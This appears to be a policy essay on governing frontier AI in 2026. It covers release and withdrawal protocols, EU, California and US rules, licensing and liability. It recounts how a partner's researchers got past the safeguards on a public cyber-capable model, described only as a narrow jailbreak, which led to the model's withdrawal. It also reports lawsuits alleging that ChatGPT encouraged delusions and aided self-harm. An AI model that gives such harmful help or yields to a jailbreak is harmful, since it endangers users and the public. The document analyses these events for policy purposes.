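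Attackers and defenders are most evenly matched when it comes to software flaws. Both do the same work to find a flaw before one exploits it and the other repairs it, so withholding the capability from everyone would leave defenders worse off. Identity checks help because a developer can ask whether a user is responsible for the system being examined. However, the estimate that open models added little risk dates from 2024 and does not cover models as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Defenders can eventually repair the flaws that such models find, but an attacker may need only one that they haven't repaired yet.

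### Resilience and the attacks of late 2026

Two and a half years after their essay, Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They favour a broad portfolio of defences, "of which alignment is only one part". They call resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected part and say it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to depend on developers keeping control of them. They still emphasise downstream defences, but their portfolio includes work on the model, so their position is not far from O'Keefe's. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had similarly presented adaptation as a complement to restrictions on models.

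Later that month the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models, or with access to hosted models bought from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

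This supports the case for downstream defences in an area where safeguards on models had not kept attackers out. Resellers weaken account monitoring and identity checks, since the person using the model may not be the person the developer approved. The NCSC's account also complicates the idea of marginal risk, because the tools gave attackers no fundamentally new ability but worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They could find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

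But an attack that good practice can prevent may still succeed, because many organisations don't follow it. In *Cyber chief* (2026), a news release from the same month, the NCSC warned that years of "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed. Martin reports that David Chismon, one of the NCSC's senior technical officials, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

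The finding also covers only attacks people had carried out with the tools they could get. If safeguards and restricted access were keeping the strongest models from most criminals, the attacks would look less sophisticated as a result. On 1 December, after AISI published its results for Astra, the NCSC issued *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that frontier models were changing the risks for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours. Few organisations that have struggled with the basics will be able to do that soon, and restrictions on the strongest models may give them some of the time they need.

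## Rules for releasing and withdrawing models

Restricting the strongest models can gain time only if someone decides which models need restrictions and can withdraw a model when its safeguards fail. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a procedure for both decisions, then considered how far governments should go to enforce it.

### Four levels of risk

Before releasing a model, the developer would assess its dangers and how reliably it can be controlled, and outside experts would check the work. The assessed risk would then determine the conditions of release.

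| Assessed risk | Example system | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but significant uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific papers as well as a person, but has no new insights | Limits on giving the weights to high-risk parties, and careful monitoring, for perhaps 12 months |
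| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but, without strong safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape vaccine immunity | Measures such as identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning, bans on some applications and strict monitoring |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reduce with enough confidence | An assistant that can design a pathogen capable of a COVID-scale pandemic and order its manufacture by itself | No release, protection against theft, and possibly deletion |

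The deployment safety problem matters most in deciding whether to release a model with a severe dangerous capability. A developer may release the model if its safeguards are good enough, and must withhold it if they aren't. "Frontier AI Regulation" calls for "sufficiently high confidence" but doesn't give a number. A regulator who demanded proof that no jailbreak exists would never allow the release, but one who accepted a misuse safety case might.

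After release, the developer would repeat a lighter version of the assessment regularly, for instance every three months, and before any large update. It would also set up channels for reporting incidents and tighten the safeguards if the risk level rose. Incident reports probably matter more for deployment safety than the regular reviews, because a working jailbreak can spread in a day.

The developer would also need the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model at short notice, which is one reason not to publish weights until release looks safe. The paper adds that developers should avoid uses in which sudden withdrawal would be dangerous, unless they have a robust fallback. Withdrawal would be dangerous, for example, in a hospital that relied on a model to sort emergency patients.

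### From voluntary standards to a licence

The mildest way to enforce such a protocol is self-regulation, in which companies agree on standards and certify that they meet them. Anderljung and colleagues thought this would help in working out what the standards should be, but probably wouldn't be enough for frontier models.

A law could instead make the standards compulsory and create a supervisory authority to enforce them. The authority could demand information, inspect sites, name offenders publicly and fine them. In extreme cases it could bar a company from the market, for example if the company ignored the regulator's explicit instructions and repeatedly released models that helped cybercriminals do billions of dollars of damage.

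A supervisory authority mostly punishes breaches after they happen. A deployment licence would require permission before wide release, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. The developer would have to meet safety standards to get and keep the licence. *Frontier AI Regulation* also considers licences for development, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies often use models internally first. US rules on experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens already work this way.

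"Frontier AI Regulation" didn't propose licensing the models of 2023. It treated a licence as justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests a chance of large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for Astra goes a long way towards meeting the first condition. The second is harder to judge because the milder approaches are so new.

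### What binds developers in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring adequate safeguards. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of these. Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

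A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. A company that signs it decides in advance what risks it will accept, releases a model only if the risks fall within those limits, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. It updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, half as often as the 2023 paper suggested. The company does not need permission to release a model, but under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and to demand that it restrict or withdraw a model.

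California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't set a standard for safeguards or require permission to release a model, so a developer with a weak framework can comply by following it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents the law as a response to the dilemma that acting early may entrench bad rules while acting late may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws, and it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

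The US federal arrangement is the hardest to categorize. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, told three agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and use the results to decide which models to cover, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to those models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any power to create licensing or preclearance requirements, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes.

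On paper, the order doesn't require companies to have adequate safeguards, publish a plan or get permission. The administration finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it a month later, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, so outsiders can't tell what safeguards it calls for. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI…*, treats the arrangement as a de facto licence. It is hard to call the order voluntary when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's path, according to S&P Global (2026).

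Some companies have adopted internal versions of these rules. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI introduced safety cases and a required review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. This resembles a licence granted in stages, except that OpenAI both writes and judges the safety cases. However, California can penalise a developer for not following such a process if the developer has included it in its published SB 53 framework.

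### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The "tools" Kessler mentioned had already been used to take two models off the market. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model that Anthropic considered better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of vetted organisations could use it, for defensive work. This is roughly how the 2023 protocol would treat a model with severe risks and some safe uses.

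On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got round the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours the next day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to do so, without details of the threat. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and users lost Fable by about 10 p.m.

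White House adviser David Sacks gave the government's reasons the following day. He said a trusted partner had broken through the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. The administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. Another official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, though a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything.

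Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had seen only a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said this method had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic also said that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. The company's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and that every model Anthropic tested, including several weaker ones, could do the same.

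If that is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but it showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Officials had some reason to worry, since only safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities, and a small breach might have pointed to a larger one. But that seems a better reason to investigate quickly than to shut off both models for everyone.

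On 26 June Commerce allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to models and prompt warning of significant jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Severity would depend on how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it.

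The episode showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within five hours of an order. It also showed that a withdrawal can be blunt, since the controls depended on users' nationality rather than on what they were doing, and took Mythos away from the defenders it was meant for.

The directive's legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the government's authority plausible but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. Export controls had not traditionally covered foreign access to software running on American servers, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill that would extend them to such access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted access for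 foreign nationals of all countries. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the directive.

Critics objected that Commerce had acted by private letter against a single company. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision and said the law didn't require them to. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the order's breadth unprecedented and found no clear reason for singling out Anthropic. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. Sacks denied that the controls were connected to the court dispute.

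### Objections to licensing

Jeremy Howard objected to licensing mainly because he thought it would concentrate power. He argued that governments and the largest companies would keep full use of the strongest models while everyone else got restricted versions, which he considered more dangerous than wide access. Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulation can strengthen established companies. They suggest subsidising smaller developers' compliance costs, consulting many interest groups, and making officials wait before they take jobs with companies they regulated.

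Those measures might reduce capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. They don't address Howard's larger concern, because much of the licence's purpose is to limit who can use the most dangerous capabilities. In late June, Mythos 5 was available to a list of major American companies and government agencies but not to the public. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous the model is, so Howard's objection is strongest where the evidence of danger is weak.

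Sacks kept licensing out of the executive order because he feared capture by the biggest labs, Axios reported, but leaving it out has not avoided that problem. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), only big companies have read the secret framework, and open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. If the standard were published, a new company would at least know what it had to do.

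Anderljung and colleagues accept that rules written too early can also lock in poor measures. Three years after their paper, Anthropic said the industry still had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. A licensing law passed in 2023 would have given regulators little to enforce on jailbreak severity, or an arbitrary standard. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by putting the general duty in a statute and the technical tests in standards that experts revise, which is roughly how the EU's Act and code work together. Waiting to write rules also causes problems. In June, officials had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justified a recall, so they improvised one in a day.

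A regulator might still know too little or act arbitrarily. The US government does have technical expertise at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers there tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable and found them extraordinarily strong, but it doesn't say whether they reached that view before the directive.

Arbitrary action looks like the more serious risk. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reported that Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, accused the government of removing America's best models "arbitrarily and abruptly". A licensing law could give officials similar power over every release. Days before the directive, Amodei had called for a government power to block unsafe models, and he wanted it to include protection against political favouritism.

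However, officials acted in June without any licensing law. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process. A statute that required published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would probably constrain officials more than the present arrangement, if it replaced their power to act by private letter. If Congress added a licence and left the existing powers in place, developers would be subject to both.

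### Liability as an alternative

Under liability rules, the developer decides whether to release a model but must pay if the model causes harm. Officials don't have to judge safeguards in advance, and the developer, which knows the most about the model, has a reason to improve them. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped users with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users.

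Liability works fairly well for harms like these, because the victims can be identified and there are records of what the chatbot told them. It works much less well for a pandemic or a national power failure, because the damages could exceed everything the developer owns, and claimants might struggle to show that the attacker couldn't have got the same help from another model. Lawsuits are also slow, and OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved by the time courts decide the cases against it.
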